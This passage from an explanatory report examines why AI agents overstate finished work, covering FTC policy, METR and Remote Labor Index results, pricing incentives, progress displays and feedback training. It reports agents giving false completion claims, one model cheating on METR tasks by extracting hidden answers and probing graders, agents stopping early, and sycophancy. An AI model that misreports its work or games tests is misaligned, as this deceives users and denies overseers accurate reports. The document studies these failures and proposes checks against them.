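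If a technical limitation caused the agent that opened 11 files to report 80, the proposed statement would generally not cover the false report. If the company had advertised the agent's reports as reliable while its own tests showed otherwise, existing law would probably be enough to act against it, as in Workado.

The hard case is a company that trains its model to please users and gets false reports of success as a side effect. User approval could count as an undisclosed goal that conflicts with accuracy. But Inside Privacy (2026), a blog of the law firm Covington, describes the FTC's theory as covering companies that *intentionally* design systems to pursue such goals. Its examples are ideology, political or public pressure, and avoiding liability under state law. A company that collected ratings in good faith and never noticed that training on them led to false reports would have a strong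 defence, but the defence would be weaker if the company noticed and carried on.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the proposal on other grounds. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth, and they urge the FTC to return to protecting consumers. The think tank TechFreedom (2026) supports at least the proposal's starting point, that AI products are not exempt from Section 5.

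In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said that companies are responsible for what their agents do. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, he compared agents with ordinary tools, saying that nobody asks what to do about a tool that does what it was told. A false report of completion is a slightly different problem, since the tool has not done what it was told. Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story", which Zweifel-Keegan takes to mean that companies will need logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Such a log would expose the 80-file report only if it also recorded which files the agent opened.

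The FTC has reportedly begun investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR. The investigation reportedly focuses on safety controls, consumer data and agents that operated outside their test environments. Zweifel-Keegan does not list false reports of finished work among the topics.

### Tests with paid work

Buyers can see how often agents finish a job by looking at tests that outsiders designed. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including design, architecture, video and data work. The average project took them about 29 hours. Agents received the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's.

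In October 2025, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of projects acceptably, 19 months after Cognition announced that Devin was completing real jobs on Upwork. Both results can be true, since a few completed jobs are enough for an announcement and the index includes much work that Devin was not built for. Over a third of the failed work was incomplete or malformed, such as videos that stopped far too early.

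Agents have improved a great deal since 2024, so some launch claims that were badly exaggerated then would be much closer to the truth now. The index measures only the work, so it doesn't show how many of the failed projects agents reported as successful.

Even a careful outside test depends on what the testers count as finishing. METR, a nonprofit, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests used to grade its work.

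METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised it to over 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It judged from other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

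OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, and METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. METR also cautions that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A company that quoted only the 270-hour figure would be citing a real calculation from an outside evaluator, but a buyer would have to read METR's post to learn that the figure counts tasks as successes even when the model cheated on them.

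## How pricing decides what counts as finished work

AI companies charge by the month, by the amount of computing a job uses, by the number of employees with access, or by the finished job. The choice affects how much the seller gains from a false report of completion, even before the customer decides whether to stay.

Suppose each file in the 80-file review costs the seller 5 cents in computing. The customer pays 10 cents a file under token pricing, or $6 for a completed review under outcome pricing. The table shows what the seller gains or loses on the job, excluding subscription and seat fees, which the seller collects either way.

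| Pricing | Agent opens all 80 files | Agent opens 11 and the user believes it opened 80 | Agent opens 11, admits it, and finishes when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | −$4.00 | −$0.55 | −$4.00 |
| Per token or credit | +$4.00 | +$0.55 | +$4.00 |
| Per seat | −$4.00 | −$0.55 | −$4.00 |
| Per outcome | +$2.00 | +$5.45 | +$2.00 |

Under every scheme except token pricing, the seller is $3.45 better off if the user believes the false report. Under token pricing, the seller would earn more by opening the other 69 files, but it also earns money from unnecessary or failed work.

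### Flat subscriptions and the cost of computing

Under a flat fee, a false claim that the job is done saves the seller money, because a user who believes it won't ask for the rest. If the product instead reports that 69 files remain, the user will ask for them and the seller will pay for the computing. The saving lasts only until the user discovers the missing work. The seller then has to do it anyway, and the customer is annoyed.

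Reducing an AI product's computing use is often harmless. Aisling O'Reilly, head of pricing at the customer service software company Intercom, told the billing company Chargebee about an AI assistant that suggested prompts to support staff. The suggestions made up nearly half of the product's operating cost, but staff used fewer than 1% of them. One change to the product doubled its margin.

It is harder to tell whether a saving is harmless when it affects how carefully a model works. Claude Code has an "effort" setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. More reasoning generally produces better work, but it takes longer and uses more tokens. Subscribers have usage limits, so they too have some interest in using fewer tokens.

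In April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, published an audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions run on four software projects between 30 January and 1 April. Claude wrote the audit, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), from the session logs. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the audit's conclusion that recent changes had made Claude "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

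The agent read 6.6 files for every edit up to 12 February, but 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits made to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%. A script that looked for phrases such as "good stopping point" and "should I continue?" blocked the agent from stopping 173 times in 17 days. The lack of blocks before 8 March is weak evidence of a change, because the developer wrote the script in response to this behaviour.

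The audit is mostly evidence that the agent did less work, not that it claimed more. When an agent stops with the message "should I continue?", the user can tell that the job is unfinished. Editing a file without reading it first is careless, but it is an overclaim only if the agent then reports having read the file.

The logs also show that a heavy subscriber can be expensive to serve. The audit estimates that March's usage would have cost $42,121 through Amazon's cloud service, but it applied an older model's prices. The developer was using Claude Opus 4.6, which costs a third as much, so the corrected figure is about $14,000. The subscription cost $400. Anthropic's own cost was presumably below $14,000, since Amazon's prices include a profit, but a company in this position has a reason to want shorter runs.

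According to the audit, cutting back on reasoning to save money ends up costing more. A model that gets the job right after 2,000 tokens of reasoning costs less to run than one that needs ten attempts with 200 tokens each. Both use the same amount of reasoning in total, but the second model has to process the long conversation ten times.

As evidence, the audit cites an 80-fold increase in requests to the model between February and March, while the number of prompts the developer typed barely changed. It attributes a five- to tenfold increase to the developer running more agents at once, and the rest to failed attempts and corrections. But the true increase was probably much smaller. The February figures look incomplete, since they show 1,498 requests for 5,608 prompts, and a prompt normally needs at least one request.

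### Anthropic's explanation

Boris Cherny, posting as bcherny, replied that one change in the audit, hiding the model's reasoning from Claude Code users, affected only the display and not the amount of reasoning. He also described two changes that could have reduced the reasoning. From 9 February the model set the length of its own reasoning, and in early March the default effort fell to medium, which Cherny called "a sweet spot on the intelligence-latency/cost curve" for most users.

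Later that month, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. The first, on 4 March, lowered the default effort to medium because the program sometimes thought for so long that it appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster. The company reversed the change on 7 April, after users said they would rather have the better work. The second change, on 26 March, introduced the bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning. The third, on 16 April, added an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more detail. One evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

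These dates explain only part of what the audit found. The lower default fits the poor results in March, but the bug could have affected only the last week of the data, and the instruction came two weeks after the data ended. Reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 by mid-February, before any of the three changes. The change Cherny dated to 9 February matches that decline more closely, although he said letting the model decide generally works better than a fixed budget.

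The 100-word limit could also have made final reports less honest, because an agent under pressure to be brief may leave out what it didn't do. Anthropic described the harm as lower coding quality and gave no figures on such omissions.

Anthropic said it never intentionally degrades its models. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), it also denied that the lower effort setting was related to a shortage of computing power. Many users suspected otherwise, because the company had suffered outages and tightened limits at peak hours. Medium effort would have made responses faster, made users' allowances last longer and saved Anthropic money, so it is hard to infer the motive from the change alone.

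Anthropic made all three changes in the software around the model, where it could reverse them quickly. Yoshua Bengio and Aditya Singhal discuss a similar pressure in training, which users can't turn off in settings. Bengio told Nolan that implicit goals such as saving computation can conflict with what the user asked for. Singhal pointed out that long answers also raise the customer's bill, so some of the demand for brevity comes from customers.

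### Paying for every attempt

When customers pay by the token or with prepaid credits, the seller earns money from each attempt. Suppose each attempt to fix a bug costs the customer $2 and the seller $1. A fix that works the first time earns the seller a $1 profit, while three failures followed by a success earn $4. A false report that the bug is fixed can also bring in more money, because the customer will come back and pay for another attempt. Under a flat fee, that extra attempt would cost the seller $1 and bring in no revenue.

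The same company can face both incentives. Axios reported that Anthropic had recently moved large enterprise customers to pricing based entirely on usage. A long series of retries therefore costs Anthropic money when an individual subscriber runs it, and brings in revenue when one of these enterprise customers does. But if computing is scarce, even a seller that charges by the token may prefer shorter runs so it can serve more customers.

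Documented cases show customers spending their allowance on faulty work. In the discussion under bcherny's reply, one user described asking Claude Code to delete a failing test and, a few minutes later, finding it "burning tokens repeatedly trying and failing to fix it". The bug that discarded Claude's reasoning made the agent work worse and also forced Anthropic's system to reprocess material it would normally have stored. Anthropic believes this reprocessing is why some users hit their limits sooner than expected, and it reset the limits for all subscribers.

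Neither case involved a seller prolonging work to earn more. The users in both cases seem to have been on plans where wasted work also cost Anthropic money. The risk is larger for customers who pay for every token, because the seller has less reason to notice the waste.

### Who counts the tokens?

A customer who pays by the token usually relies on the seller's count. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, point out that there are many ways to divide the same text into tokens. A model might write "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". A dishonest provider could report "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charge for four tokens, and the user would see the same word. If generating a token costs the provider half its price, the false count triples its profit on the word.

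One defence is to require providers to publish the probability the model gave each token, so that strange divisions would stand out. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest division that still looks plausible is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that always works. But a dishonest provider doesn't need the longest one. The researchers wrote a simple algorithm that splits a few tokens, checks whether the model could plausibly have produced the result, and reports the true count if not.

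In tests on answers to 600 prompts, the algorithm overcharged by up to 11.2% with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, when the model could sample from a very wide range of tokens, but by only 0.28% under the strictest limit tested. All of these tests used a high level of randomness, as is common in creative writing. The extra revenue exceeded the cost of running the checks.

The paper shows that token pricing rewards this kind of cheating, but it doesn't show that any provider cheats. Competition could make the problem worse. A provider that halves its advertised price and doubles its reported token count earns the same per answer as an honest rival, but looks much cheaper.

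As a remedy, Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character, which users can count for themselves. They proved that if every character costs the same, this is the only scheme that adds up per-token prices and gives the provider nothing to gain from misreporting how the text was divided into tokens. Per-character pricing would still reward long answers and repeated attempts, and users could not count the characters in reasoning the provider hides.

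### Paying by the seat

Business software companies often charge by the seat, meaning a regular fee for each employee with an account. The seller earns the same this month whether its agent finishes five jobs or fifty, but its later revenue depends on whether the customer renews and for how many seats. The manager who decides on renewal may never have read any of the agent's reports and may rely on a total such as "4,000 tasks completed this quarter". The seller could gain more from overstating that total than from any single false report.

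A successful agent can also cost the seller money. A company with a 100-person support team might pay $50 a month for each seat. If an agent takes over 30% of the work and the company cuts 30 jobs, the seller loses $1,500 a month. This gives the seller a reason to charge for the agent separately.

According to Chargebee, Intercom considered charging for each conversation with Fin, its customer service agent, but potential buyers worried that Fin would fail and that they would have to pay for it on top of their human staff. Intercom decided to charge only when Fin resolved a conversation without human help.

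### What Fin counts as an outcome

Businesses use Fin to answer questions from their own customers. Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, sets out how Intercom charges for it. The business pays at most once per conversation, at these rates for chat and email:

| What happens | Charge to the business |
|---|---|
| Fin answers, and the customer replies "That helped" | $0.99 |
| Fin answers, and the customer leaves without replying | $0.99 |
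| Fin's answer frustrates the customer, who leaves without asking for more help | $0.99 |
| Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a human | Nothing |
| Fin asks a clarifying question, and the customer never replies | Nothing |
| Fin follows a procedure that the business designed to end with a human | $0.99 |
| A technical error stops the procedure | Nothing |
| Fin finds a sales prospect who meets the business's criteria and routes them as instructed | $9.99 |

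Intercom calls the first case a confirmed resolution and the next two assumed resolutions. When Fin runs on another company's helpdesk software, an assumed resolution requires 24 hours of silence after Fin's last reply, according to Intercom's *Fin pricing*.

When a customer stops replying, Intercom earns $0.99 if Fin's last message was an answer and nothing if it was a question. If a customer's message is unclear, guessing what it means is therefore more profitable than asking for clarification. There is no evidence that Intercom trains Fin to guess, but a company that tuned an agent to maximise this revenue could end up with one that guesses.

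Intercom removes the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. This protection covers only that conversation, so the original charge stands if the customer phones instead or gives up. Starting a new conversation could trigger a second charge.

A conversation is normally free if the customer asks for a human, but there is an exception. Businesses can set Fin to collect information before it hands a customer over. If a customer asks for a human but gives up when Fin requests more details, Intercom still marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it. Sher's article says the business never pays if a customer explicitly asks for a human, which is hard to reconcile with this exception.

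### From resolutions to outcomes

Until 12 March 2026, Intercom charged only for resolutions. It then began charging for "outcomes", which also include some conversations that Fin hands to a person. A business sets up a procedure for a task such as a disputed transaction, Fin gathers the details and perhaps takes some action, and a person finishes the job. Intercom charges $0.99 for this if the handoff was a step in the procedure.

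The business pays nothing if Fin hands over a conversation because it can't answer, or because of a rule the business set for all conversations. Two customers with the same dispute could therefore have much the same experience, but the business would pay for only one of the conversations, depending on where it had written the instruction to bring in a human.

Intercom had a reasonable argument for the change. When Fin collects account details and checks a transaction, it saves time for the human who makes the final decision. O'Reilly had told Chargebee that Fin did "a lot of valuable work" for which Intercom could not charge. Businesses also decide whether to use these procedures, and the new outcomes don't count towards Fin's published resolution rate.

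But the change shows how a seller can charge for more things without its product finishing more jobs. Intercom now defines an outcome as Fin completing the action the business configured it to perform. This could describe useful work, but it doesn't require that the customer get what they wanted. The definition for phone calls is even looser. Fin Voice delivers an outcome when a caller asks a question and receives at least one answer from the business's help material, and the call then ends.

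### A worked bill

Suppose Fin handles 1,000 conversations in a month. In 300 of them the customer confirms that the answer helped, in 400 the customer stops replying after an answer, and in the other 300 Fin hands the conversation to a human without charge. Intercom charges for 700 resolutions, so the bill is $693 and the reported resolution rate is 70%.

If 100 of the silent customers got no useful help, Fin really resolved 600 conversations, or 60%, and each real resolution cost about $1.16 instead of $0.99. If 200 got no help, the true rate is 50% and the cost about $1.39. The bill and the reported rate are the same in every case, so the business can't tell from them how many conversations Fin really resolved.

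Intercom's rule corrects the bill only when unhelped customers return to the same conversation and ask for more help. If all 100 do, the bill falls to $594, the resolution rate to 60% and the cost of each real resolution to $0.99. If they all give up instead, these figures don't change.

Charging only for confirmed resolutions would undercount them, because many people who get a good answer close the window without confirming that it helped. The business would pay for 300 resolutions, and Intercom would have to charge $2.31 each to earn the same amount. Intercom would also have a reason to make Fin pester people for confirmation.

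The 100 wrongly billed conversations are overstatements, but Fin need not have said anything false in them. It may have given unhelpful answers, which Intercom billed as resolutions because Intercom assumes that a customer who stops replying has been helped.

### Intercom's case for the scheme

Intercom argues that outcome pricing gives it the same interests as its customers. In *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026), Intercom's chief technology officer, Darragh Curran, wrote that charging for resolutions tied the company's revenue directly to Fin's performance. More than 7,000 teams were using Fin, and its average resolution rate had risen every month to reach 67%.

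O'Reilly made a stronger version of the argument. Intercom pays for computing whenever Fin takes part in a conversation, but earns money only if the conversation counts as an outcome. Intercom therefore loses money on a failed conversation, whereas a company that sells tokens would charge for it. She said credit systems based on token use leave most of this risk with the customer.

The argument is right about failures that Fin escalates, but Intercom earns the same $0.99 from an unhelped customer who leaves without saying so as from a happy one. Intercom therefore has an incentive to reduce visible failures, which mostly means giving better answers but can also mean making failures harder to see. Curran's 67% combines confirmed and assumed resolutions, so it can't be used to tell better answers from hidden failures.

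Businesses can look up every conversation Intercom charged them for, set a hard limit on spending, and tell Fin to escalate sooner. Someone who reads a sample of the 400 silent conversations will spot many wrong answers, but the business would probably have to ask the customers to find out whether they solved their problems.

### How rivals define a resolution

HubSpot, which sells sales and marketing software, moved its customer service agent to outcome pricing in April 2026. It charges $0.50 per resolved conversation and promises that customers pay only when the agent completes its task. According to Resolve247's *HubSpot Breeze Pricing Change* (2026), a conversation can count as resolved if the agent shares a source such as a help article and doesn't hand it over to a human. Resolve247 sells a competing product, but if its description is accurate, HubSpot could charge for sending someone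 an article they had already read.

Customers of Zendesk, one of Intercom's main competitors, complained about its definition of an automated resolution before its new prices took effect in 2024. In the Zendesk forum thread *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, a customer with 14 support staff reported about 1,300 automated resolutions in 30 days, against an allowance of 210. The customer said that many were false and expected to pay over $10,000 a year more for a bot that hadn't changed. Another customer estimated that at least half of resolutions were false. Both were facing a price rise, and no published count supports their complaints.

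The rules Zendesk introduced that August required 72 hours of inactivity and a check by an AI model that the bot's response was relevant, though a relevant response can still leave the problem unsolved. If the bot included help articles in a generated reply, the customer didn't have to click on any of them.

Zendesk's current rules, from May 2026, are stricter. After 72 hours without a follow-up, a language model reads the conversation and assesses whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. If so, Zendesk calls the outcome a "verified resolution" and deducts it from the customer's paid allowance. If not, Zendesk calls it a "contained resolution" and doesn't charge for it.

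In the worked example, a perfect evaluator would pass the 300 confirmed conversations and the 300 silent ones where Fin had helped. The business would pay for 600 resolutions instead of 700. But Zendesk also changed its reported resolution rate to include contained resolutions, so the dashboard would still show 70%. A manager who compared suppliers by resolution rate would see no benefit from the stricter billing.

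When it announced the scheme, Zendesk said that customers pay only for outcomes that are "genuinely, confirmably resolved". This claim is too strong because the check relies on the text of the conversation. The evaluator can detect that an agent answered the wrong question, but it can't verify that a promised refund exists. The airline agent in Advani's example would probably pass if the customer believed it and didn't write back within three days. To catch that failure, Zendesk would have to check the airline's payment records before charging.

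## How interfaces show progress and success

The screen gives a customer an impression of progress as soon as the work starts, while the bill comes after it ends. The harness produces some of what appears on the screen and the model writes the rest, often when neither has checked the work.

### One task across the screen

In the 80-file review, the user first sees a waiting message, such as "Reviewing your files…" beside a spinning icon. The harness typically shows it after sending the request to the model and removes it when a reply arrives. The message means only that the software is waiting, and the agent may not have opened any files by the time it disappears.

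An interface may also show a running list of steps, such as "Read 3 files". The harness usually adds a line when the model makes a tool call, so the list is better evidence than anything the model writes about its own work. If the task covers 80 files and the list stops at 11, an attentive user can see that 69 are missing. But some products add the line when a call starts, whether or not it succeeds, and a file can count as read even if the model received only the first page.

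Many products also show a summary of the model's reasoning, such as "Checking the payment files for errors". A model writes this summary, which can describe actions the agent never takes. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent whose summary describes finding a product that meets every requirement, when the agent had failed to apply the right search filters.

Tick marks that come from different events can look identical on screen. Some coding agents keep a task list, which the model updates by calling a tool. When the model marks "Review payment files" as complete, the harness draws a tick, which shows only that the model reported the task as complete. A tick beside a test result appears after a program has run the test and returned a pass, so it is evidence, but only about what the test covers.

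The model writes its final report after it stops calling tools. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared final reports with the logs of 5,115 real coding sessions. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven.

Some of these reports included things that hadn't happened. One report read "All tests pass" when the agent had run no tests and had only searched the test files for text. According to another, the agent had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no such command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to count unsupported claims automatically, but the results disagreed with manual classification too often to show how common such claims are.

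An agent's report tended to match the log when the agent followed its plan, but when it departed from the plan, the report tended to look more like the plan than the actual work. For example, an agent that planned to edit the code and test it might skip the tests but still report doing both. The comparison is rough because it sorted everything into six broad types of action, such as reading and writing.

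### Counting attempts as results

Software often counts attempts and displays the total as a count of successes. Suppose a program sends 40 web pages to a search engine and adds one to a counter each time. If the search engine rejects them all, the screen still shows "40 pages submitted". To count correctly, the program has to wait for each reply and count only the acceptances, so the programmer has to write more code and decide what the program should do when no reply comes.

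In *The model will tell you it worked when it didn’t* (2026), Roland Leth, a developer who uses Claude Code, describes finding almost exactly this fault on a personal website. A feature that notified search engines about changed pages reported how many it had submitted, but the receiving service was rejecting every one. Leth noticed only while looking for something else. A control for clearing stored pages also reported success for page names that didn't exist. In all, three features from the same quarter had similar faults.

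Leth owned the site and read the reports, so nobody profited from the false counts. The fault can arise without a commercial motive. But a company that sells software has less reason to look for it, because a high count pleases customers.

An agent's own display can also overstate what the agent has done. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that operates a web browser. Participants asked the agent to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, and one participant also wanted garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser, which was on the same screen as the log, contained two.

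### Why people like to see effort

*The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) found that people value a service more when they can see it working. In the first experiment, 266 people searched for flights on a simulated travel website. Some got results instantly, while others waited between 10 and 60 seconds. All the waiting conditions showed a progress bar, and half also showed a changing list of the airline sites supposedly being searched, along with the fares supposedly found so far. Everyone received the same flights. People who saw the list rated the service 5.36 out of 7 on average, against 4.96 for those who saw only the bar.

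In a second experiment, 118 people tried two competing sites, one of which gave instant results. When the slower site showed the work it was doing, more than 60% preferred it, even after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it after 30 seconds and 23% after 60.

One explanation is that people simply learn from the list how much work the site does. Buell and Norton tested this by showing some participants a list of about 100 sites before a 30-second wait. These participants thought the program had searched about 53 sites, compared with 28 among those who watched the search live, but they rated the service lower. The results fitted a different explanation, that people who watched the work felt the company was trying hard for them and were grateful.

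The fourth experiment is the most relevant to overstatement because it varied the amount of work. The site searched either 3 airline sites or 36, and the best flight was the same in both cases. Showing the work raised participants' ratings of the service, their satisfaction and their intentions to use it again, but the amount of work had no significant effect on any of these. Participants also misjudged how much work the site had done, guessing on average about 7 sites when it had searched 3 and 13 when it had searched 36. People who watched the search guessed higher than those who saw only a progress bar, although the results page showed everyone the true number.

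The benefit of showing work was not statistically significant among people whose site searched only three other sites, so the experiment doesn't show that a display can fully make up for a lack of work. Showing work can also lower ratings when the result is poor. In the last experiment, a simulated dating site searched for a "perfect match" and returned a profile with an attractive, average or unattractive photograph. When the photograph was unattractive, people who had watched the site work for 15 seconds rated the site 2.47, compared with 3.23 among those who had seen only a progress bar.

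Showing effort is therefore most likely to benefit an AI company when the customer thinks the result is acceptable. This is true of the customer who receives a neat report on 80 files and can't easily tell that the agent skipped 69 of them. The experiments used simulated websites, so it is unclear whether the effect is as large for agents that people use every day.

### When a false display helps the user

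Some false displays are useful. In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) use the title phrase for deception meant to benefit the user as well as the developer. In one of Adar's examples, described in Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?*, Netflix quietly suggests popular films when its personalised recommendations fail. Viewers get slightly worse suggestions but can keep using the service.

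The tax software TurboTax displays an animated progress bar that appears to track its calculations. The University of Michigan's *Just wait…trust me* (2017) explains that the animation is preset and exists to build customers' confidence. The University of Waterloo's *Is honesty always the best policy in design?* points out that the software considers every deduction with or without the delay. The bar therefore exaggerates the effort but not the result. The same article notes that the delay could also benefit the seller, since customers may feel better about paying for something that looks difficult.

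An older example, from the early electronic telephone exchanges of the 1960s, is closer to a false report of completion. The exchanges sometimes misdialled, and engineers let the call go through to the wrong number instead of playing an error message. Most callers assumed the mistake was theirs and dialled again. They at least discovered that the call had failed, whereas a user who sees a tick beside an unfinished review may never find out, and so lose the chance to finish it. Such a tick is hard to call benevolent, even if it makes the product more pleasant to use.

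### Do people check what they see?

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete short Python tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the supplied checks did not catch, so the participant saw a pass. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants still left the fault in place in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

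In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some further checking after seeing the pass, but often their checks could not have revealed the fault. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code might not expose this mistake, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it.

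In one experiment, a visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task had come in between. The second result comes from just six people. Every hidden fault came with a passing check, so the experiment can't show how many faults participants missed because of the pass.

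Showing more of the agent's process doesn't reliably help users find errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 participants judge completed tasks using three kinds of summary. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's actions and the most with a summary organised around the task's requirements. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. In a final study, also with 12 people, a new interface that listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

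*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on the wrong answers when they saw sources or inconsistencies.

Greater trust in an agent can be justified. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes an agent whose steps users could inspect as it worked. Those who checked more carefully trusted the output more, perhaps with good reason. But comments from two participants in *ReUseIt* (2025), a study of web agents, suggested that trust can collapse when an agent misreports its own behaviour.

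Experiments give some support to the case against flowcharts and live lists of work, though the flowchart result comes from a very small study. None of these experiments separately tested waiting messages or the ticks a model gives its own work. Judging by what triggers them, these displays could mislead people, but how often they do is unknown.

### Linking claims to evidence

Interfaces can counter overstatement by linking each claim to the tool call that supports it. In the 80-file review, if the report linked to only 11 files, readers would easily notice that the other 69 were missing.

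For web agents, HANSEL picks out the pages an agent relied on for its answer, restores the search filters it used, and highlights the relevant text. This saves a lot of reading, because in the 96 tasks Zhang and colleagues examined, agents took about 12 steps on average, of which only three mattered for checking the answer. If an agent answered from memory without visiting a relevant page, HANSEL would have no evidence to show, and the user could see that it was missing.

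Zhang and colleagues tested HANSEL with 14 people, who each checked eight answers, four with HANSEL and four with a more ordinary display of logs and source links. When participants judged an answer correctly, they took 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it. Their accuracy was 82% with HANSEL and 75% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the agent's answer was wrong, they still failed to correct it about a third of the time. But their average confidence was higher with HANSEL, at 6.1 out of 7 compared with 4.8. Some participants confirmed that the agent had taken the expected steps, then accepted its answer without examining whether those steps were right.

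The links can be incomplete or irrelevant. HANSEL missed about 14% of the pages that human annotators considered necessary, and about a fifth of the pages it selected were unnecessary, according to the annotators. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also cites research showing that citations can increase trust even when they give weak support. A link to a file proves that the agent opened it but doesn't prove that the agent reviewed it properly.

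### Marking what nobody checked

A display with only a tick and a cross has no good way to show that the agent could not check something. A third status, such as "not checked", would solve this. In the 80-file case, the agent could then mark 11 files as reviewed and 69 as not checked.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose a similar label for claims about outcomes. If an agent writes "All tests pass", the interface would check the log for a test run and label the claim if it found none, however confident the agent sounded.

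It is difficult to decide automatically which claims to mark as unsupported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The human coder found 63 claims unsupported, but the model had accepted 37 of them. An interface that relied on this model would have left more than half of the unsupported claims unmarked, which could make them look more trustworthy than if nothing were marked. A seller may also hesitate to show many "not checked" labels when a rival's product shows only ticks.

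### Checks before the agent can finish

The harness can also run tests itself. Sarajčić (2026), in *The agent said it ran the checks*, recommends doing this with a "Stop hook", a command that the harness runs when the agent tries to stop. The agent can finish only if the tests pass. Otherwise, the harness sends back the results and the agent has to keep working. This is more reliable than telling the agent to run the tests, because the agent might forget, run the wrong command or misreport the result.

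The rest of the product still has to use the result of a check. Sarajčić found that OpenAI's Codex could report a completed turn after the checks had failed and the hook had run out of attempts. It could also return exit code 0, the usual signal that a program succeeded, so a dashboard that read only the exit code would show a success.

Tests can also miss the problem. Leth added a safety check to a food diary, which made one operation 22 times slower. Almost every test would still have passed, because the tests checked correctness, not speed. One test happened to have a time limit, which exposed the slowdown.

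Jobs without software tests need other checks. *ReUseIt* suggests comparing a web agent's claims with changes to the page, screenshots and technical logs. A harness that counted the items in the shopping cart would have caught the missing item in the pizza order. In the 80-file review, a harness could block the agent from finishing until the agent had opened every file. The agent could still open all 80 files and ignore their contents, but the harness would no longer label the run a success if the agent stopped at 11.

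## How user approval and engagement reach the model

A user who believes a false report that a task is finished may give the reply a thumbs-up, and training on that approval can teach the next version of the model to overstate its work. Experiments from 2024 showed this in small models. The best-documented case of such training going wrong in a commercial product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which involved flattery rather than false reports of finished work.

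### From a thumbs-up to a new version

Companies collect user approval in several forms, including thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and return visits the next day.

Side-by-side choices usually go into a reward model, a separate model that scores each reply and predicts which one people will choose. In the standard formula, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is

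1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts that 73% of people will choose A. Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions match the choices people made, then train the language model to write replies that score highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Companies can train a model on thumbs ratings without having anyone compare replies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used a method that learns from single conversations marked good or bad. They point out that an AI company gets these ratings for free but has to pay outside workers to grade replies.

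Users' reactions can also determine which version of a model a company releases. In an A/B test, the company gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among the measures OpenAI uses in these tests. A company that also trains on thumbs ratings gets little independent evidence from such a test, because users who can't see that the model skipped files will approve of a false report during both training and testing.

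### Judging a report without seeing the work

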